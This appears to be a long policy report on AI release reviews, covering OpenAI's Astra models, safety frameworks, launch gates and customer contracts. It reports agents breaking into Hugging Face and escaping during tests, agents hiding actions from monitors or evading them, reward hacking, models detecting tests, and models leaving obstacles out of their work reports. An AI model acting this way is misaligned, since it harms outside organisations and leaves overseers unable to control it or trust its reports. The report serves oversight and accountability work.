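In the worked example, a day of delay costs the company $10 million. Skipping the monitors would save two days, worth $20 million, but risk a fourteen-day pause costing $140 million, so it would save money on average only if the chance of such a pause were below one in seven. The executives could not have known the real chance, but two of their employees had told them it was higher than they thought, and checking whether they were right would have taken very little time.

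The first of two good objections is that some of the delay would have come anyway. Astra's hacking ability required stronger protections regardless of what happened in July, and OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company also could not have avoided the large job of rebuilding its research environments. Doing that work in the spring, while the old environments were still in use, might have shortened the delay, but nobody can say by how much.

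The other objection is that monitoring might not have prevented an incident. An alert a day before the breach helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had greatly expanded its monitoring before the September escape. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into outside systems during tests, although Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake and did not have to break out. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* notes that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, only two of which involved an OpenAI model. OpenAI calls the July break-in a "warning shot" for the whole industry and expects other companies' models to reach similar abilities soon.

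That defence is only partly convincing. The New York Times counted about a dozen incidents involving OpenAI's systems, the largest known number for any developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had disclosed the Bing test, blamed poor security and sloppy training at OpenAI in particular, but said its rivals were not much better. The count is high partly because OpenAI has looked hard for incidents, and by late October its review of past activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations. Even so, given OpenAI's own finding about the monitors, they would probably have limited the July incident.

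Skipping the monitors therefore probably lost OpenAI more time than it saved in July. It explains much less of the delay to Astra, and it explains the September pause poorly, because the fault then was in the network restrictions. These calculations exclude the harm to Hugging Face and the other organisations whose systems the agents entered.

### Whether the halts show a working process

A more favourable view is that OpenAI's safety process worked, because the company found problems and stopped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities were outpacing its safety work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called that month's pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, so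 OpenAI was slowing down without knowing whether its closest rival would do the same.

OpenAI also reacted faster the second time. In the spring, it decided to begin halting the tests more than seven weeks after agents were first seen on the internet. In September, judging by the company's count of 11 days, the pause began on the day of the escape.

The July halt is poor evidence for this view. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert, and neither the employees' emails nor the observations in May had led anyone to stop the tests. OpenAI says weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It has since set clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a run.

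OpenAI had also taken another internal model out of use before the break-in became public, then added safeguards and restored access. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi praised the decision but argued that the company had become better at catching the model's attempts to get around restrictions without removing their cause. The September escape gives that criticism some support, although it involved a different model.

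The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI's own tests found the fault before any customer did. The company announced the cancellation one day before its annual developers' conference, when it would have liked something new to show. But OpenAI also gave up fairly little. GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old, and the company had added two more models to the range the week before, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported. The August delay tested the company's resolve more, because OpenAI held back a model that it expected would put it ahead of Anthropic.

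Outsiders also can't check how GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Jain described the faults in general terms, and in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, observed that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. The several academics quoted there welcomed the decision to halt the rollout, and Fazl Barez of Oxford added that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

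Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

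OpenAI's process worked best at release, when a model had to pass certain tests before customers could use it, and worst inside the research department, where a hacking test could start in July with no monitor running. The company now applies some controls earlier, requiring a monitor for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or is tested with tools.

This rule would probably have caught the July agents sooner, but it relies heavily on models revealing their plans in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the new model is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

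## How to tell from outside whether a review was cut short

OpenAI itself later disclosed that its monitors were off during the July tests. Most releases come with no such disclosure, but a journalist, customer or regulator can still learn a good deal from the launch announcement, the system card and the reports of outside testers.

| Step | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the release date with the date of the system card | Announcement, card, change log | The card came out late or omits a version on sale |
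| 2. Find how many days outside testers had | Card, testers' own reports | Testers name work they could not finish |
| 3. Check whether the tested version is the one on sale | Version names and dates beside the results | The company changed the model or its filters after the tests |
| 4. Compare the tests with real use | Descriptions of the test sets | Single questions for a product that people use for hours |
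| 5. Compare the safety framework with its previous version | Dated copies, web archives | A requirement disappeared shortly before launch |
| 6. Compare the company's results with independent ones | Public trackers, government institutes | Outsiders found much worse behaviour |

A warning sign doesn't prove that the company rushed, but it tells an outsider what to ask.

### Dates and testers' time

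OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on release day, and its change log lists revisions on September 9, six days later. Anyone who saves a copy on the first day can later see what the company changed. Readers can also check which versions a card covers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover the Pro version.

The work testers could not finish is usually more informative than the number of days they had. METR said a short testing window limited its findings on o3, and Apollo Research said the same about its findings on GPT-6 Astra.

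Silence from a tester is harder to interpret. According to contract excerpts OpenAI has published, its outside testers must keep secret both the contract terms and anything they learn from using an unreleased model. A tester may therefore need OpenAI's permission to disclose how long it had. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and does not cover non-commercial research on a publicly available version. A journalist who gets no answer before a launch may get one later, once the tester has repeated the work on the public version.

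A company can also show what it did with outside advice. For *gpt-oss*, two models that anyone can download, OpenAI simulated an attacker who retrains the larger model to do harm, and asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent, and explained why it rejected the other three urgent ones. Readers can judge from such a list whether the reviewers had any influence, which they can't judge from the number of days a review took.

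### The version on sale

After making a late repair to GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that outside red teams had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that UK AISI could not properly test that configuration, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The red teams came from outside the company, but OpenAI ran their campaigns and reported the result itself.

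A company should repair the faults testers find, but each repair makes the earlier results less reliable. The best evidence that a review was not cut short is therefore a dated retest of the final version, preferably by whoever found the faults.

A model's name doesn't identify its version. ChatGPT's default model was called GPT-5 Instant in both August and October 2025, but OpenAI's changes in between raised its score on one new test of conversations about mental health from 27.3% to 92.6%.

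### Tests that resemble real use

OpenAI wrote that mental-health test for the October update, so the card it published at GPT-5's launch could not have included the low score. By the time of the update, people had been using the August version for about seven weeks. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update.

GPT-4o scored 100% in a category covering self-harm on OpenAI's older set of harmful test requests, which means that none of its answers broke the company's rules. In August 2025 OpenAI also published GPT-4o's scores on a newer set of longer, more realistic conversations. This set splits the category in two, and GPT-4o scored 73.5% on one part and 84.9% on the other.

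The parents of a teenager who died have sued OpenAI, alleging that the older test used single harmful questions to GPT-4o without follow-up, according to *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege* in Daily Citizen, an advocacy organisation's news site. OpenAI's description is compatible with this allegation, since the company calls the newer test conversations "highly multi-turn" and less straightforward than the old requests.

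The length of the conversations may explain only part of the drop from 100% to 73.5%, because OpenAI made the newer set harder on purpose. The set concentrates on difficult cases, so 26.5% is not the share of ordinary conversations that went wrong. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times, so the version it tested in 2025 may have behaved differently from the one it launched in May 2024.

The older test had stopped being useful. GPT-4o and o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, both scored 100% in its self-harm category, but on one part of the newer set GPT-4o scored 73.5% and o4-mini scored 90.1%. OpenAI acknowledged that its recent models had reached the top of the old scale. An outsider needs no technical knowledge to see that a table can't show which model is safer if every model scores close to 100%.

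An outsider can list how people use the product and then look for a test of each use. A companion chatbot needs tests with long, emotional conversations, and a coding agent needs tests in which it works for hours with real permissions. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which simulated users hold extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

### Changes to the rules

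A company can also shorten a review by requiring it to cover less. OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, and released o3 the next day. The revision removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities the company tracked.

The timing of a rule change alone is weak evidence that a review was cut short, because a new model is often the reason for writing new rules, and a revision can make them stricter. An outsider should apply the old rules to the results in the system card. If the model would have needed more tests or stronger safeguards under the old rules, the company should explain why it no longer does.

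Developers can also stop reporting a test. When OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing results from its older set of harmful requests, it gave a good reason and offered a harder replacement. If a developer drops a test without giving a reason or a replacement, it is reasonable to ask why, particularly if the previous model did badly on it.

This step reveals only changes to public documents. In an internal conversation, Google lowered the fairness score it expected before Bard's launch, and outsiders learned of it only because employees talked to reporters.

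### Independent tests after release

Most public figures on the safety of AI models come from the models' developers. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which brings together 17 tests of how AI agents behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. Gray Swan also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, but the partnership does not seem to have gotten Nvidia a good score, since one of its models came last for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads.

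One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Three other OpenAI models came next, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

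Gray Swan says the rate of cheating should be very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, a model with 100 independent chances is slightly more likely than not to cheat at least once. At 4.1%, the probability is about 98%.

A good score on one risk is weak evidence of a good score on another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, but another Google model had done very badly on cheating. The tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken when a user keeps pushing, which a test using only single requests would miss.

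Results also depend heavily on who designs the test. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety built CheatBench, which also measures how often models cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. The next most honest model was Muse Spark 1.3, at 39%, so any OpenAI model in the ranking must have cheated at least that often. On Gray Swan's test, four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5. The two organisations may have tested different OpenAI models, but a customer who had seen only CheatBench's ranking would have had a different idea of which company to trust than one who had seen only Gray Swan's.

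Some of these differences come from how cheating is defined and what instructions the model is given. UK AISI counts it as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses an AI monitor to find cases and treats its rates as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss some. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

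A gap between a company's figure and an outsider's is therefore weak evidence of a poor review unless both measured the same behaviour in the same version of the model under similar instructions. Comparing two models on the same test is usually safer. If a company claims that its new model cheats less than the old one and an independent test shows the reverse, the company needs to explain the discrepancy.

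### GPT-6.2 Astra, step by step

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came only days before Anthropic's debut on Wall Street. OpenAI therefore had a reason to hurry as well as a reason to be careful.

The system card was public by early December at the latest, so any delay was less than three weeks. Unless the finished version existed before the September pause, OpenAI had 47 days from October 1 to finish training, test the final version and decide to release it. That is enough time for a serious review, but not for a six-month review like GPT-4's.

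thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main safety findings from the card. In these, OpenAI gives no number of days for outside testers and lists nothing that they could not finish. A journalist would have to put both questions to the testers.

OpenAI made at least one late change. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol were easier to jailbreak than before, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. This may have been quick to do, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra in a way that let the company make it refuse more when a user looked dangerous. thezvi judged that the change only partly solved the problem. An outsider would want to know which tests OpenAI repeated afterwards, and whether anyone outside the company repeated any. OpenAI also offers Astra for Law, a configuration for lawyers, and its customers should ask whether the card's results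 apply to it.

It is harder than it was for GPT-4o to judge whether the tests resembled real use. OpenAI reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that imitate work by agents. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in real use. thezvi argues that equal scores therefore suggest a decline in alignment. That is possible, but the quoted findings don't show how much this detection affected the model's scores.

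OpenAI found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, which matters a great deal to customers. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it described its work to users, yet it released the new models with a similar weakness. The weakness may have been much milder this time, but outsiders can't tell without GPT-6.1 Astra's results and the standard it had to meet.

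The evidence on changes to the rules is mildly reassuring. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the High threshold for speeding up AI research. A company that wanted to avoid extra safeguards would have had a reason to find the model just below that threshold. To finish checking for rule changes, an outsider would still have to compare the framework's wording in November with the version in force at the previous launch.

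Gray Swan's result, published about two weeks after the launch, supports OpenAI's claim that the model behaves well as an agent. But the reward-hacking test measures cheating on a task, and a model can do a task honestly and still fail to mention an obstacle in its report.

The evidence gives no clear sign that OpenAI cut this review short. Its tests found several faults, and it acted on at least one before the launch. Knowing how many days the testers had and whether OpenAI retested after the late change would help most to settle the question.

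### What the check can miss

A single warning sign can easily mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies shorten one review in five, and that the system card comes out late after 60% of shortened reviews and 20% of full ones. Out of 100 releases, 28 would have late cards, 12 after shortened reviews and 16 after full ones. Only 43% of late cards would therefore follow a shortened review.

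Suppose an outside tester also complains of too little time, and that this happens after half of the shortened reviews and 5% of the full ones. The probability that the review was cut short rises to 88%. This assumes that full reviews produce the two signs independently. An understaffed company might publish late and give outside testers too little time even after testing thoroughly itself, and 88% would then be too high.

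A review can also take fewer days because the tools are better, as OpenAI argued about o3, and a small update needs less new work than a new model. An outsider should therefore ask whether the company spent less time rerunning fixed tests or less time searching for new dangers.

A long testing period can also be wasted. Running OpenAI's older test for another six months would probably have given GPT-4o the same perfect score on self-harm.

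Companies choose much of what they publish, even where the law requires some disclosure, and this is the hardest limit for an outsider to overcome. OpenAI, for example, picks the tests that go into its system cards. Yet most of the doubts about GPT-6.2 Astra come from weaknesses that OpenAI reported itself. A developer that published only its best scores would have given critics much less evidence. An outsider comparing two companies should therefore count unanswered questions against them as well as the faults they admit.

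## Who inside a company can stop a launch

Outsiders usually learn that a review was shortened after the product is on sale. People inside the company can act sooner, but only if its release process gives them the authority. Google's reviewers advised against launching Bard, and a manager changed their assessment. OpenAI's tests found faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company cancelled it. Both companies knew of the problems in time to stop the launch, so the outcome depended on who made the decision and under what rules.

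### The decision and the right to refuse

A product head knows the product best and can decide fastest, but also has the most to lose from a delay. Meta gave its product teams the final say on privacy risks. This arrangement may be acceptable for a small update that the company can withdraw the next day, but it is hardly acceptable for a model that can break into well-protected computers.

A chief executive can weigh one launch against the rest of the business, and can't credibly claim that someone else made the decision. But chief executives answer to investors, and in the worked example, one who served only the shareholders would launch the product.

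A safety committee that is held responsible only for incidents has the opposite bias, toward delay. Suppose the company has already delayed the launch, and another three weeks of tests would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9%. The extra tests would cost $215 million and prevent an expected $22 million of harm, but a committee that counted only the harm would still vote to wait.

Board members face less deadline pressure and can overrule the chief executive, but they meet rarely and depend on executives for much of what they know, so they are better placed to hear appeals than to approve every release.

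OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to launch, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's framework, OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms, and the group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". To stay on, a member who often objected would need to be reappointed by the people whose launches those objections had disrupted.

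Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together. That is closer to a veto, though the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. The trust is an independent group that can elect most of the board even after the share sale, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Requiring this extra approval is a good rule, because executives under pressure from rivals are poor judges of whether those rivals justify taking a risk.

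A veto for reviewers would have stopped Bard, but it would also stop some launches that should go ahead. A reasonable compromise is to let reviewers refuse a launch and let the chief executive overrule them, but only if the chief executive gives written reasons and the board receives a copy of the refusal before the launch. The chief executive can then weigh the harm of launching against the harm of delay, and no manager can quietly edit the reviewers' objection.

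### Pass marks and testing time

People who have spent a year on a model that narrowly misses a pass mark will easily find reasons why the mark was wrong, which is the argument for setting the mark before testing. OpenAI does this for its automated tests, but its final judgement on whether a model has crossed a threshold is "holistic". In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they might miss new dangers or be too cautious. It now has to argue that a model is safe enough.

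Anthropic's worry is justified, since the flattering GPT-4o update passed every fixed test. But a company can fix the pass marks and still leave room for judgement. Any failed test blocks the launch, and the company can also decide to stop a model that passed. Anyone who thinks a mark is too strict can propose a new one for the next model.

A threshold for stopping a launch also has to specify how much certainty is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the document isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI left the required level of assurance vague. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but two honest reviewers could disagree about whether one successful jailbreak in a thousand attempts meets that standard.

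OpenAI's framework sets no minimum time for evaluation. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on its Risk Reports within 30 days, but it publishes those reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so the review doesn't have to delay a launch. The UK AI Security Institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

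Suppose a company has planned 14 days of testing before a launch, but training finishes eight days late. Without a guaranteed testing window, testers get six days. If the company guarantees the 14 days, the launch slips eight days instead, which costs $80 million in the worked example and gives managers a strong reason to finish training on time.

The objection to a minimum number of days is that no single number suits every model, and the minimum can become the standard allowance. In August 2026, Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, described a wait with no set length. Work on training runs that fell short of the new security requirements would wait "as long as it takes to get there", she said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An open-ended wait is better than a fixed period when the requirements are clear. When they are vague, a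 team in a hurry can declare that it has met them, so a minimum number of days offers some protection.

### Staff who object, and what the company pays for

The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring before the July break-in wrote to executives, who wanted the tests to move quickly. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a possible violation and commits the company to investigate, but it has no rule on when the board must hear about a report. Under Anthropic's more specific policy, staff can report anonymously and choose among several recipients. The board gets quarterly updates and must hear promptly about any report that proves correct and involves a serious safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage public safety warnings.

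These promises come from the employer, and a worried employee has to trust the employer to keep them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, describes how the company reports safety incidents to the authorities, but an employee who thinks a test is too short has no incident to report yet.

Some employees resign instead. David Robinson, who led the writing of the Astra system card, left OpenAI and said the industry needed to change its culture as well as its rules, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September wrote that colleagues understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). Resignations inform the public, but they also remove people who might have objected to the next launch.

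Bonuses can undermine a gate without anyone breaking a rule. Neither company's framework covers bonuses, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a product head will earn $200,000 for launching on time, and the company can take the money back after a serious incident. Skipping three weeks of tests raises the risk of an incident by two percentage points, which costs the product head an expected $4,000. Running the tests means missing the deadline and losing the whole $200,000. The threat of losing the bonus later therefore does almost nothing to discourage skipping the tests, and the company would do better not to count review time toward the deadline.

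Reviewers need a fixed salary. If they earn more for blocking products, they will find trivial faults, and if they earn more for approving them, they will overlook serious ones. Shares are harder to deal with. Anthropic doesn't let outside reviewers have a financial interest in the company, but its policy has no such rule for the two people who decide. At a company worth about $1.5 trillion, shares could easily matter more to them than a bonus.

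### OpenAI's clause about rivals

All of these rules can change, and competition is the most likely reason. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

To use the clause, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

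There is a good argument for the clause, which is that OpenAI's refusal to help with a weapon prevents less harm once anyone can get the same help from a rival's model, while OpenAI's customers still put up with the restrictions. But the clause also lets the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could go down to 41% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

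Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the judgment. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) state their general conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. That seems a fair reading of the text, though OpenAI's halts in 2026 show that a company can do more than its framework guarantees.

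### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank GovAI. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. It argued that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. An executive said in an interview quoted by Semafor that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

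Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also keeps two conditional promises to delay models that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. It will delay such a model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

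Under conditional promises, unlike the old pledge, a rival can't win customers by shipping while the company waits. But neither of Anthropic's promises applies in a close race with one careless competitor, when pressure to cut safety work is greatest. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause in that situation.

Critics also doubt that anything in the new policy is binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by May 26. Frequent revisions may be improvements, but a launch gate offers little assurance if the company can change its rules between launches.

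On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement charging that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI among the signers. The signers accused the company of using its reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its commitments. More than 1,000 people had signed within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The statement is about the company's conduct and doesn't rest on tests of its models.

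Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay will last longer if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic can evidently still slow down without a pledge. But it chose when to do so, after raising $81 billion from investors, and nobody outside the company could have predicted the delay from its policy.

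### Whether OpenAI had to pause after July

OpenAI kept its promise to stop at the Critical level, but people disagreed about what the promise meant. For a model at that level in cybersecurity, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal.

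After the Hugging Face break-in, several experts told Nolan (2026) of Fortune that OpenAI's models appeared to have crossed that line. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. OpenAI did not directly say whether the models had crossed the line, but promised a technical report. Johnson conceded that the framework's wording left room for dispute, because the flaws may not have covered "all severity levels". The framework also doesn't define how many systems count as "many".

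OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had placed at the Critical level, which implies it had not placed the July models there. Even for Astra, it paused only the activities that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

That reading of the rule is defensible because the halt is supposed to last only until the company has specified suitable standards. But OpenAI was writing the standards while it applied them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On August 18, when Astra may already have reached that level, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

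GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In February, critics said the company had skipped the required safeguards against a misbehaving model inside its own systems. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, according to Fortune (2026).

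The critics have the better argument about the February case. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk but does not make it a condition in the list of required safeguards. The July case is much closer. In both cases, the company itself chose the interpretation, and it stood to lose from a stricter one.

### Restricted release

A company can limit a launch instead of stopping it, by restricting who can use the model or some of its abilities. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected partners. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei later listed "delaying Mythos" among the company's costly decisions for safety. OpenAI sold Astra widely but at first offered its most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers.

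The difference matters commercially. In the worked example, suppose the company sells only to partners during its three weeks of testing, and they bring in $3 million of the extra $10 million a day. Suppose also that the overall risk of an incident falls from 3% to 1.2%, a slightly smaller drop than if nobody had access.

| Choice for three weeks | Company alone | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −$175 million | +$225 million |
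| Sell to partners only | −$116 million | +$244 million |
| Sell to all, without the dangerous ability | +$10 million | +$370 million |

The figures compare each choice with an immediate full release. The last row assumes that the company keeps $9 million a day and that withholding the ability reduces the risk just as much. Withholding the ability is the only one of the three choices that a company would make purely out of self-interest, but it works only if most of the danger comes from that ability and the company can separate it from the rest of the model.

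Restricted release has limits. It gives partners an advantage over competitors who have to wait, and a small group of users will miss rare faults. It also doesn't protect against what a model does during tests. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face without any customer involved. A company can also use a restricted launch to claim to be first before it finishes testing, so extending access from partners to the public needs separate approval.

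### A model gate

The numbers below are a starting point for a large new model. A small update that the company can quickly undo needs much less.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Decision | The chief executive decides, but the head of safety can refuse |
| Overruling a refusal | In writing, with reasons; the board gets both texts five working days before launch |
| Pass marks | Fixed before final tests; changes apply only to the next model |
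| Evaluation window | At least 15 working days from when testers receive the final version |
| Late repairs | Whoever found the fault tests the repair |
| If the model fails | A fallback chosen before the results: an older version, a restricted release or nothing |
| Wider access | A new approval, with conditions set in advance |
| Objections | Any employee can write to a named board member, who tells the board before launch |
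| Pay | The clock for launch bonuses stops during review; reviewers get a fixed salary |
| A careless rival | Only the board can lower a requirement, and the company announces it before launch |

The fallback makes the other rules easier to follow, as OpenAI's plan to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o showed. But a gate changes who decides and what they know. It doesn't make a delay less expensive, so a chief executive who expects to lose $175 million by waiting still has a reason to overrule the head of safety or appoint a more agreeable one.

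A company can also adopt every rule in the table and ignore them in practice. Several signs suggest that a gate is only formal:

- It has never delayed, changed or restricted a release, although reviewers have raised serious concerns.
- Approval comes within hours of the final results, before anyone could have studied them.
- Managers decide what a threshold means only after a model may have crossed it.
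- Reviewers can't find out what happened to their advice.
- The tests cover the public product while staff run the same model with fewer safeguards. Alan Chan of GovAI said that companies' published tests may not have represented where the models were actually running, according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*.
- The company has announced the launch date to customers and has no fallback, so a refusal would embarrass everyone who could issue one.

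## Contracts that make safety work pay

A contract can offset the $175 million that the company in the worked example loses by waiting, which a release gate can't do. If customers will buy a model only after the three extra weeks of testing, the company has to wait to get their business. Waiting becomes the more profitable choice once those contracts add more than $175 million.

When a company decides whether to delay a release for safety tests, only the profit that depends on the tests counts in favor of waiting. Suppose the delay costs $175 million, and 40 banks and hospitals each offer business worth $5 million in profit if the company finishes the tests first. That is $200 million, so the company gains $25 million by waiting. If half of them would buy the model anyway, only $100 million depends on the tests, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the company ships without waiting.

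### What business customers can require

| Clause | What the supplier must do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | Hand over safety results before delivery | The results describe an older version or easy tests |
| Audit right | Let the customer's auditor inspect tests and records | The customer never uses it |
| Indemnity | Pay the customer's losses from named harms | A cap keeps the payment small |
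| Incident notice | Report serious incidents within a fixed time | Nobody has defined "serious" |

Microsoft has used an indemnity to make other companies test their products. In 2023 it promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over what its AI tools produced. Customers who built their own products on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud qualified only if they had tested those products for copied material and kept a report of the results. But the promise covers only copyright, which is a small part of what can go wrong with a model.

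In the worked example, the company delays the launch only if an incident would cost it at least $10.75 billion. It already expects to lose $2 billion from an incident, so an indemnity to customers for wider harm would have to add at least $8.75 billion to change its decision. Suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees, which is about $5 million for a customer paying $5 million a year. A customer therefore has more influence over the launch by withholding payment beforehand than by claiming damages afterwards.

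### A sample clause on minimum testing

The following is a starting point for a lawyer to adapt.

> 1. The Supplier will not release a New Model to anyone until an Independent Tester has had the final version, with its safeguards, for at least 15 working days.
> 2. The tests will include tasks of the kind and length listed in Schedule A.
> 3. The Supplier will give the Customer the tester's report, including a list of work the tester could not finish.
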